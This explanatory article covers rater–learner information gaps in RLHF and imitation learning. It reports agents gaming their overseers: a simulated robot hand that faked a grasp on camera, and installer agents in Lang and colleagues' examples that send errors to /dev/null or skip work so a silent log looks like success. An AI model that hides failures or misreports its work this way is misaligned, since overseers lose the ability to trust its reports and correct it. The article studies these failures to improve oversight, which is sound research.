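# When Raters Cannot Tell What the Learner Saw or Knew

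## What the rater sees and what the learner acts on

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from a rater, usually a person and sometimes another model, who judges their behaviour or demonstrates a task. The learner is the robot or model being trained. The two often differ in what they could observe, read or know when the learner acted, and any such difference is an information gap. For example, a person watching a robot arm on a screen cannot feel how firmly the gripper holds a cup. If the same person stands beside the arm and steers it by hand, they may see a second cup outside the robot's camera view. Most training methods use the rater's signal without adjusting for either gap.

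### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over a whole course of behaviour, such as an evening, though many algorithms count later rewards a little less than early ones. In reinforcement learning, the thermostat starts by switching the heater more or less at random and shifts its policy towards whatever brings a higher return.

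Suppose nobody can write down a formula for a comfortable evening. The householder can still train the thermostat by rating each evening from one to five, by picking the better of two evenings, or by working the switch herself for a few weeks while the thermostat records the temperature and what she did. In the last method, called learning from demonstration or imitation learning, a learner learns to reproduce the actions that a teacher took in the same situations.

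The householder cannot judge the thousands of evenings that a learner may need to try. Engineers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to her judgements and use it to score the rest. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. RLHF is now one of several late stages in training a language model, alongside imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable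 answers.

The usual mathematical model of a comparison supposes that the rater picks behaviour A over behaviour B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))),

where G is the return, β sets how sharply the rater discriminates, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large difference into near certainty. If the rater sees everything, this works very well in theory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate an earlier result: unlimited comparisons of this kind pin down the return of every course of behaviour, up to a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best. The guarantee rests on the rater's full view.

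### What a rater may be missing

Suppose the thermostat's sensor is in a cold hallway while the householder sits by the fire. She gives the evening a low score because the heater ran when her room was already warm. But the sensor read 60 degrees all evening, and running the heater was the correct choice given that reading.

The thermostat here works under partial observability, meaning that its observations do not fully determine the state of the world. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes such a learner as receiving a transformation of the true state, so a good policy has to draw on the history of its observations and actions. The householder also has only a partial view, which differs from the thermostat's.

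In this example, she lacks the learner's observations. For a robot, these are the camera images, touch and force readings, and joint positions; for a software agent, they are the logs and the output of the commands it ran. A rater may also lack the learner's context, which is the text it was working from, such as a developer's instructions placed before the conversation, web pages retrieved by a search tool, or earlier turns of a chat. An answer that looks evasive on its own may follow an instruction that the rater never saw. A rater may also lack the learner's internal state, including what it knew, how sure it was, and how it reasoned its way to the action. Two language models can give the same correct date in identical words, one from solid recall and the other by a lucky guess.

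The distinction matters in practice because observations and context exist as files, so a developer can show the rater the camera feed or the retrieved page. But the developer can only estimate what a model knows, for example by asking it the same question many times and checking whether the answer stays the same.

### Seeing less and seeing more

A rater who sees less than the learner has to guess at the rest, and the score depends on that guess. Lang and colleagues model a learner that sees the whole state and a rater who sees only observations and forms a belief about what happened. In the comparison formula, they replace the true return with the return the rater expects given that belief. They prove that when the same behaviour always produces the same observations, a policy is optimal under RLHF if it maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater, even with infinitely many comparisons.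 The best-known case of behaviour that only looked good is a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. Lang and colleagues note one exception, which they call unrealistic, in which a rater who knew the learner's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences could give correct feedback without watching.

The opposite problem arises when the rater sees more than the learner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a person who guides a robot around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not register. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when there is no obstacle. A rater who gives scores can also expect the learner to act on information it had no way of getting, for example by marking down a travel assistant for recommending a café that closed this morning.

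Engineers often create this second kind of gap on purpose. A simulator can supply exact speeds, contact forces and the shape of the terrain, none of which a physical robot measures directly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this privileged information and describes a standard method for using it. Engineers first train a teacher policy with the privileged information, then train a student policy to reproduce the teacher's useful behaviour from ordinary sensor readings. This method has produced working robots, but exact imitation may be impossible where the teacher relies on a fact that the student cannot infer from its own history of observations.

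A rater who sees more than the learner still does not know how little information the learner had. A demonstrator who knew that the robot could not see the obstacle might have chosen another route or another sensor.

### The fork in the road

A short calculation shows what a learner takes from a better-informed teacher. Let x be what the learner observes, h a fact that only the teacher can see, and a an action. The best imitation available to the learner is

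P(a | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · P(a | x, h).

The learner averages the teacher's behaviour over all the hidden facts that fit what the learner can see, weighting each by how likely it is.

A teacher drives up to the same fork every day. A sign there directs traffic left on half of the days and right on the other half, and the teacher reads it and takes the correct road without slowing down. The learner's camera is too coarse to read the lettering, so the learner sees the same fork and blurred sign every day. Training rewards it for giving high probability to whatever the teacher did. Because the teacher turned left on half of the days, the learner turns left half the time, whichever way the sign points.

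The learner also does this at full speed. The teacher never braked at the fork, whichever way the sign pointed, so both terms for braking are zero. The learner behaves as if it had picked a reading of the sign at random and then believed it. The same averaging is one possible explanation for why language models hallucinate, or confidently invent facts.

Copying can leave the learner worse off than always making the same choice would. If the sign pointed left on 70% of days, an imitator who couldn't see it would turn left on 70% of days and take the correct road on 58% of all days (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A driver who also couldn't see the sign but always turned left would be correct on 70%.

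Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general version, which they call policy averaging, and they call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. In their example, the goal is at one end of a corridor. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only a few squares around itself. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there, but the imitator steps left or right with equal probability until it can see an end.

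In their second example, three of four doors open freely. One of these leads to a reward of 2 and the other two to a penalty of 2. The fourth door leads to a reward of 1 but needs a code, which a student can find by trial and error. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and walks through it. A student who imitates the teacher doesn't know which door that is, so they pick among the three free doors at random and average −⅔, while a student who ignored the teacher could get 1.

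More data, a larger model or any other adjustment to the learner cannot fix this. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the same average for a language model that imitates a better-informed teacher, and gives the size of the remaining error. The error equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden fact, which is how much the action reveals about the fact to someone who already has the learner's view. At the evenly split fork, this is exactly one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

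The learner could stop the car and walk up to the sign, but no demonstration shows this because the teacher had no need to do it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about a fruit-picking robot trained on human pickers, whose demonstrations never include the exploration the robot needs. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studies image-reading models whose teacher gets a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. It says such a student must learn to notice when a better view would help, find that view, and then answer correctly. The teacher's answers supervise only the last of these skills.

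Training on reward can do better here than imitation. Suppose the reward is 1 for taking the correct road, −1 for taking the wrong one and −0.1 for stopping to read the sign. Guessing then averages zero and stopping earns 0.9, so a learner that tries stopping even a few times has reason to keep doing it. Weihs and colleagues therefore have their student imitate the teacher where it can reproduce the teacher's choice from its own observations, and learn from reward elsewhere. Adding reward training after imitation is less reliable. In the four-door game, the student must first unlearn its preference for the free doors and then find the code by chance, which is hopeless if the code is long.

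Some hidden facts become clear over time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that a learner with a memory can match its teacher's average performance over a long run if its history eventually reveals the hidden fact and it can recover from early mistakes. The learner also needs the teacher's advice on the situations it gets itself into, because recordings of the teacher's own driving contain no wrong turns. If a driver on a long journey takes the wrong fork and a milestone reveals the mistake a mile later, the error has little effect on average performance. The guarantee does not cover mistakes the learner cannot recover from, such as driving off a cliff.

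### Credit assignment

Even a rater with a perfect view usually judges a whole stretch of behaviour rather than each part of it. Credit assignment is the task of working out which action, belief or line of code deserves the praise or blame for the result. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a limited amount of experience. They stress how hard it is to tell a lucky outcome from an informed decision when feedback comes late and without reasons.

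Existing methods often use crude rules to decide which actions a score applies to. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes how TAMER, an early system for training by live human scores, spreads each score over the last few actions of a fast-moving learner, using a fixed guess about timing. Standard RLHF attaches one reward to an entire answer. That is tolerable for a paragraph but much less so for an agent that takes dozens of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. With one reward at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

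An information gap makes this worse, because the rater may not even be able to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here as a story about a server. An agent restarts the server before half of its runs, exactly when a warning light is on, and the log omits the light. Every run succeeds. The restarts may have prevented failures when the light was on, and would have been harmless when it was off. Or the runs with the light on may have been going to succeed anyway, and restarting with the light off would have caused failures. Averaged over all runs, restarting raises the success rate by ½ in the first case and lowers it by ½ in the second, but the log is the same in both. A rater who has only the log cannot tell whether restarting helps or hurts on average, however many runs it records.

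### Errors that every rater shares

Collecting more ratings helps when raters err independently, because their errors tend to cancel out, but it does not remove a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of such a bias. If some condition affects a fraction f of the labels and shifts the chance of preferring one answer by δ, the pooled preference moves by f × δ. With a fifth of the labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a tie becomes 53 to 47, however many labels are collected. The reward model learns this bias as if it were a real preference, and the learner is then optimised against that model. The paper is about stress among paid annotators, for which it offers a hypothesis and invented figures, but the calculation applies whatever the cause of the bias.

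Researchers can measure this problem in rater models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, using items that a hundred people had already labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes and scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and finds that shared errors persist when the model family, prompt style or training seed changes.

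Those judges made the same mistakes even though they could see the full question. Raters who lack information have a simpler reason to make the same mistakes, because they all look at the same screen. If the camera angle hides the space between the gripper and the cup, every rater will see a firm grasp, and adding a second camera would help more than adding a thousand raters.

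## A robot hand and a software installer: failures the rater cannot see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and video-game players with an early form of RLHF. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took a person less than an hour. In another task, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot hand that should have grasped a ball instead moved between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp on the raters' screens.

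A flat video shows little about depth, so a hand around a ball and a hand some way in front of it can look nearly the same. Suppose a rater sees either one and thinks a grasp is 90% likely. The rater will then give a real grasp and a fake one the same score, about 90% of what they would give if they were sure the hand was holding the ball. The fake is presumably much easier to learn, since the fingers don't have to close on anything.

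To fix this, OpenAI's researchers drew thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth. The account gives no figures for how well this worked, but the reasoning is sound, because once the two behaviours look different, raters can score them differently. The fix also depended on somebody noticing the trick and working out which information the raters lacked. That is feasible with one hand and one ball, but harder with an agent that runs hundreds of commands on a computer and leaves a long log.

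### An installer judged by its log

Lang and colleagues study this second situation with a deliberately small example. An agent has to install a driver for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such chips. The rater sees only a log of the messages that the agent's commands print.

Once the driver is in place, the agent has three options. It can stop. It can install CUDA with normal logging, which reports success or failure. Or it can install CUDA and send any error messages to /dev/null, a file on Unix-like systems that discards whatever is written to it. With this last option, the log still shows a successful installation but shows nothing if the installation fails.

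The driver is worth 1 to the user and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed installation costs 5, and a hidden failure costs a further r, which measures how much the user minds the concealment. With r = 1, the four possible outcomes have these true returns:

- stopping after the driver: 1
- a successful CUDA installation, with or without the trick: 11
- a failure that the log reports: −4
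- a failure that the agent hid: −5

The log shows a working driver and then nothing, whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. What the agent learns depends on how likely the rater thinks each explanation is. Lang and colleagues write B(s | o) for the probability that the rater gives to a history s, meaning everything that happened on the computer, after seeing observations o. For this log, they call the probability of a hidden failure p_hide, so the probability that the agent stopped is 1 − p_hide. The theory allows any belief, whether the rater reached it by careful reasoning or by habit.

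The rater then compares logs by their expected returns under this belief. This gives every history a second value, its return as it looks to the rater:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all histories s′.

Here O(s) is the log that history s produces. A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the histories it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same histories. Ordinary RLHF ends up maximising J_obs.

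With r = 1, the rater values a silent log at (1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−5) = 1 − 6 × p_hide. A rater who thinks a cover-up is 50% likely therefore gives the log −2. An admitted failure gets −4, so an agent whose installation has just failed does better by hiding the failure.

Suppose the installation works half of the time. Installing with normal logging is then worth 3.5 on average (half of 11 plus half of −4), and the rater values it correctly. Installing with the trick is worth only 3 but looks worth 4.5, because the rater scores each hidden failure as −2 when it is really −5. Stopping is worth 1 and looks worth −2. RLHF selects the trick because it looks best to the rater.

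### How suspicious the rater has to be

The agent gains nothing by hiding a failure if the rater scores a silent log no higher than an admitted failure. The two scores are equal when 1 − 6 × p_hide = −4, so p_hide = 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks a silent log has an 80% chance of being a cover-up is below that threshold and still trains the agent to hide failures.

The threshold for other values of r is 5/(5 + r). If the user minds concealment as much as the failure (r = 5), a suspicion of one half is enough. If the user hardly minds it, the rater has to be nearly certain. The formula doesn't include the chance that the installation works, because the trick and normal logging earn the same rating when it does. When Lang and colleagues trained agents across a range of penalties and suspicions, the agents switched from hiding to normal logging exactly at the formula's threshold.

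A very suspicious rater can also teach the agent the wrong behavior when the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose it succeeds one time in ten. Attempting it openly is then worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver and collect its 1. But a rater with p_hide = 0.9 treats stopping as a probable cover-up and scores it −4.4, while it scores the open attempt at its true average of −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will almost certainly fail and to report the failure, because only then can it show that it isn't hiding one.

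A more trusting rater doesn't solve this either, because the agent goes back to the trick below the threshold of 5/6. The trick looks better than stopping however suspicious the rater is, because it leaves the same silent log as stopping when it fails and occasionally produces a visible success. Lang and colleagues show that no value of p_hide leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy if the chance of success is above zero but below a third.

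### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues name these two failures and prove that, under their assumptions, any policy that wins on ratings but not in truth must show at least one of them. They start from two measures of the rater's error. The overestimation error of a history is how far its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction:

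E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives the policy's overestimation and underestimation errors. With even odds and a half-suspicious rater, hidden failures happen half the time and each looks 3 points better than it is, so the trick has an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging.

In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates a policy more than it overestimates the truly best policy, and also scores it higher. The hidden errors are an example. In overjustification, the rater underestimates a policy less than it underestimates the best one, but the policy has a lower true return. The doomed but open installation is an example, because it cuts the underestimation error from 5.4 to zero but lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues also describe a doctoral student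 who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed but hurt the project.

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues borrow a philosophical account that defines deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent with seven states and four actions can meet that standard, because it needs only a training signal that rewards the false belief.

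The proof that one of the two must occur is short. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy that is best by ratings but not in truth has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is best in truth but not by ratings. Its advantage in J_obs must come from the last two terms, so it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification. In the example with even odds, the trick lowers true return by half a point but adds 1.5 points of overestimation, so it is rated one point higher.

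The theorem assumes that the same history always produces the same observations. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. But the theorem does not imply that every rating error is a sign of trouble. Lang and colleagues give one example of a best policy that the rater overestimates, and another of an inferior policy that the rater underestimates. Errors matter when they differ between policies, because overestimating every policy by the same amount would change neither the ranking nor the resulting policy.

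### When silence is good news

In a second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log. A "verbose" setting also records successes, but it produces a long printout that the user would rather not read.

Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long printout 4, and a failure −1. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the quiet version is worth 2 on average and the verbose one 1.5, so the agent should install quietly. A rater who sees Python succeed and then silence assigns probability p_default to a successful quiet installation.

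An agent that skips NumPy produces the same silence, and the rater values it at 5 × p_default. With p_default = 0.9, skipping looks worth 4.5, far more than any real attempt can get, so the agent skips. If p_default is below 0.3, skipping looks worth less than the 1.5 of the verbose installation, and the agent accepts the penalty for the long printout to prove that it did the work. It never learns to install quietly, because a quiet installation looks the same as skipping when it succeeds and worse when it fails. In the experiments, agents behaved as predicted except in four settings, where they chose verbose logging although the theory predicted skipping.

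This example also shows that the definition of "overjustification" is broader than the word suggests. The agent that skips NumPy is a plain case of deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the rater never underestimates it and it performs worse than the best policy, even though it has justified nothing. This doesn't affect the theorem.

### Would it help to know what the rater believed?

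The white lines in the robot-hand experiment improved the rater's view. Lang and colleagues also consider leaving the view unchanged and correcting the inference drawn from the rater's scores. If the engineers knew that a rater assumes a 50% chance of a cover-up whenever the log shows nothing, they could treat the score for an empty log as an average over two histories, one with a cover-up and one without, and try to recover the score the rater would have given each.

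Sometimes this works and sometimes the average can't be undone. Lang and colleagues describe the problem with two linear maps. The first, Γ, takes a reward for each state of the computer and adds these rewards up into a return for each history. The second, B, takes a return for each history and averages it into an expected return for each log, using the rater's beliefs. Ratings depend on the true return G only through B·G. If some change G′ to the return averages out to zero for every log, the rater's choices stay exactly the same. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of B, written ker B. Only changes that could come from some reward on states need considering, and these form the image of Γ, written im Γ. The changes in both sets,

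ker B ∩ im Γ,

are the ambiguity that remains after unlimited ratings from a rater whose beliefs the engineers know exactly. A return function fits all the ratings if and only if it equals the true one plus some member of this set, plus a constant. If the set contains only zero, the ratings settle what the rater wants.

In the CUDA example, the rater's comparisons leave much more undetermined. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used /dev/null. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely, and both are actually worth 11. A reward model that gives 111 to a success with /dev/null and −89 to a success without it has the same average, so it fits every comparison the rater could make. An agent trained on that reward model would use /dev/null every time, even though the model accounts for the rater's beliefs correctly.

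The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because other logs supply the missing information. The rater can recognise an agent that stops at once, one that fails to install NumPy before Python is installed, and one that fails afterwards. Comparing the first two gives the difference in value between stopping and failing. Adding that difference to the value of a failure after Python gives the value of stopping after Python. The only remaining unknown is the value of a quiet success, which can be calculated from the score for the silent log. With p_default = 0.9, the rater scores silence 4.5 points higher than stopping, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. The method fails only if the rater is completely certain what silence means, because the scores for silence then contain no information about the other possibility.

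Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four cases in which ordinary RLHF learns the wrong policy, with r = 1 throughout.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about silence | Ordinary RLHF learns to | Belief-aware RLHF learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | install and hide errors | install and hide errors | install with normal logging |
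| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | install with normal logging | stop after the driver | stop after the driver |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | stop after Python | install quietly | install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | install with the long printout | install quietly | install quietly |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. The theory predicts both NumPy results. The failure in the first row comes from the ambiguity. Several reward functions fit the ratings equally well, and training arrived at one that favours hiding errors. The CUDA task in the second row has the same kind of ambiguity, so the ratings didn't guarantee a good result there either. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The agent reached the same policy in all ten training runs, but repeating a run doesn't add the information the ratings lack.

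The table therefore supports the correction in one task and shows its limits in the other. The test is also very easy. It has only eight possible histories, a simulated rater supplied the exact probability of every choice between them, and the researchers knew the rater's beliefs because they had specified them.

### Getting the belief slightly wrong

Nobody will know a real person's beliefs to that precision, so it matters how much a small mistake costs. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred return. If the error in the belief matrix is at most ρ, then

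‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where G̃ is the inferred return and Q is a number that depends on the true beliefs and on the environment. A similar bound limits how much true value the resulting policy can lose.

However, Q can be large when the rater's beliefs come close to merging two things that should stay distinct. For a sense of this, suppose that in the NumPy example the true p_default is 0.9 and the engineers assume 0.85. They will infer that a quiet success is worth 4.5 / 0.85, or about 5.3, instead of 5. If the true figure is 0.1 and they assume 0.05, the same error of five percentage points makes them infer 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, twice the right answer. An agent that believed this would attempt installations with a one-in-ten chance of success, which are not worth the risk.

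More ratings won't correct such a mistake. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, find the same limit in a related problem, where the learning system itself has to infer the hidden state from an imperfect model of the world. More comparisons from people reduce part of the error in the learned reward, but the part that comes from the faulty model shrinks only if the model improves.

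### How far the installer resembles real raters

The examples also assume that people choose according to the formula. Lang and colleagues say that real people don't. They regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive. That is plausible for the failures of ordinary RLHF, but less reassuring for the correction, which has to invert the formula and can go wrong if the formula is wrong.

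*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found in a study with human raters that preferences also depend on something the rule leaves out, which is what the rater thinks the agent is capable of. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. A rater who expects skilled driving will prefer a clip of the cliff road, and a rater who expects mistakes will prefer the detour, even if both saw the same clips and agree about what happened in them. B(s | o) describes only what the rater thinks has already happened, so it can't represent this difference. The study's priming also shifted raters' preferences, which suggests that a belief model fitted to one group might not suit another with different instructions.

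The model also leaves out later consequences. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the model counts only the user's benefit during the interaction, even though a misled user may go on to act on what they were told. Lang and colleagues set aside the fact that many agents write their own reports. In their examples, the log depends only on the state of the computer. An agent that can also describe its work to the rater can influence the rater's beliefs more directly.

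The basic pattern also appears well outside toy environments, in a coding agent judged by rendered scenes and in studies where language models learned to mislead human raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised a model's rate of unsupported positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown. None of this work tests the correction, though, because no one recorded the raters' beliefs and used them in training.

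### Beliefs about features

A person who reads a log of several thousand lines comes away with a few impressions, such as that the installation worked or that the code looked tidy. They don't assign a probability to every history that could have produced the log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features, the properties of behaviour that a rater cares about.

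Their model assigns each feature a value. The true return of a behaviour is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. To learn from a rating, the system works out which feature values would explain it given the rater's beliefs, then applies those values to the features that are really present. In the robot-hand case, the rater gave a high score because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. The system should attribute that score to grasping and give the hovering hand a low score.

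One of their examples concerns a rater who reviews code and misses a security vulnerability. Suppose valid code is worth 1 to the rater and a vulnerability −5. The rater gives the flawed block a 1 because they noticed nothing wrong. If this rater never notices a vulnerability, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind one, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the data as well as one that penalizes them.

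Suppose the rater spots the vulnerability in another block and scores that block −4. The system can then infer that valid code is worth 1 and a vulnerability −5. If it also knows that the first block contains a vulnerability the rater missed, it can correct that block's value from 1 to −4, even though the rater never changed their mind about it. Roughly speaking, the rater only has to recognise each kind of flaw some of the time, provided the system knows when they did.

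Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. A model is complete if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in the things they were shown. They illustrate this with a child who scores four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. Given how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction each story contains, these four scores are enough to work out the child's taste: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral instruction.

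### Covering a belief model nobody has written down

Nobody has a list of the features real raters use, let alone a record of what they believed about each one. Lang and Forré address this problem by requiring the engineers to know less. The engineers' model only has to cover the rater's model rather than match it, which means that for any values the rater might hold, the engineers' model can reproduce both the true returns and the ratings that follow from them.

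In symbols, let Λ turn feature values into returns and let 𝓔 turn them into ratings, with hats on the engineers' versions. The engineers' model covers the rater's if for every permitted set of values v there is a permitted v̂ such that

Λ̂v̂ = Λv and 𝓔̂v̂ = 𝓔v.

If the covering model is also complete, any values that fit the ratings under that model will give the true return. The engineers can then learn what the rater wants without finding out which concepts the rater thinks in.

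These two requirements are in tension. A richer model can cover more kinds of rater, but it also allows more explanations of the same ratings, and it is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. Lang and Forré show this in a small example inspired by the robot hand. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button. The rater watches from below, so they can't tell which row the hand or the button is in. The engineers know that only pressing can earn a reward, but they don't know where pressing earns one.

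Suppose the rater doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected. The engineers can then use a model that treats every arrangement separately but gives the same reward to arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. This model covers the rater's and leaves no ambiguity. Without the symmetry requirement, the model still covers the rater's, but the ratings no longer determine the rewards. For example, a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image cancels out from the rater's viewpoint. The engineers therefore need to know something about the rater's values in advance, because they can't learn it from the ratings alone.

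For practical use, Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model in place of the list of features. Other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in such a model's internal activity. Engineers would give the model exactly what the rater saw and fit a linear function from its internal activity to the ratings. Then they would give the model the complete record of what happened and apply the same function. In the simplest version, the only change from ordinary RLHF is that during training the reward model receives no more than the rater did. Ordinary RLHF may give the reward model the full record while the rater has only part of it, which trains the reward model to attach the rater's mistaken scores to the true events.

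The simplest version works only if the model and the rater draw the same conclusions from the same observations. If the model judged depth in the robot hand video better than the raters did, it would represent the hand as hovering, see a high score, and learn that people like hovering. For such cases, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human rater, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. The linear function reads the model's internal activity, which may still represent the truth even when the model writes what a mistaken person would write. A smaller difficulty is that the guarantee assumes the rater gives actual scores. It generally fails when the system has only choices between pairs, which are the usual form of feedback.

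Lang and Forré did not test the proposal experimentally, and no one appears to have tested it since. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that existing belief models need belief states specified by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train agents against a second model that reads the full record.

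## A maze robot and teleoperated arms: teaching through the robot's own sensors

A person who demonstrates a task often has more information than the robot, and an obvious remedy is to remove the extra information. Crick, Osentoski and colleagues (2011), in *Human and robot perception in large-scale learning from demonstration*, tested this with 132 people, who gave 276 demonstrations by driving a robot in a maze over the internet. Some drivers saw live video from the robot's camera. Others saw only the marker tags the robot could recognise.

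### Driving by video and driving by tags

A marker tag is a printed pattern that software can find in a camera image. The software typically reports which tag it found and where the tag is relative to the camera. The maze robot's camera captured everything in front of it, but the tags were the only part of the picture the robot learned from.

The learner was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, the questions on one branch might be whether tag 7 is in view and then whether it is less than half a metre away, and the action might be "turn left". A standard algorithm builds such a tree by finding the question that best separates the moments when drivers took different actions. It splits the data by the answer and repeats the search on each part. When no useful question remains for a part, that branch ends in the most common action among the part's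 examples.

The video drivers finished the maze 36.3% faster than the tag drivers but crashed more often, 1.15 times per run compared with 0.45. Crick and colleagues describe the tag drivers' own performance as worse, which is true of their speed but not of their crashes.

The tag drivers were much better teachers. When trained on about 4% of the data, the robot taught from video was less than a third as successful as the robot taught from tags. The gap widened in a maze where the drivers had given no demonstrations and narrowed when the researchers trained the robots on all the data.

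### Was it the information or the driving?

Both groups looked through the same camera, but the video drivers could use more of the picture than the robot could. A driver who saw an opening between two walls could steer through it, and the training data would contain only the steering and whichever tags were in view. Two moments with the same tags but different walls could then have different actions, and the tree would be unable to distinguish them. Because both groups shared the robot's viewpoint, this result doesn't show that a teacher should see from the robot's position.

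But the tag drivers also drove differently, going in straight lines and turning on the spot. A path like that has few distinct actions and long stretches where the right action stays the same, so it might be easier for a decision tree to learn even if the driver had seen the whole maze.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the display and the controls independently. In each display group, half the drivers would steer freely and half could only drive straight or turn on the spot. If simple driving makes the difference, video drivers with the simple controls should teach as well as tag drivers with the same controls. If the missing information makes the difference, the video drivers should still teach worse.

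A second test would need only the recordings, provided they include the video. Researchers would train one model to predict the drivers' actions from the tags alone and another to predict them from the tags and the video. If the video drivers were reacting to walls, adding the video should greatly improve the predictions of their actions. It should help little with the tag drivers, who never saw the video.

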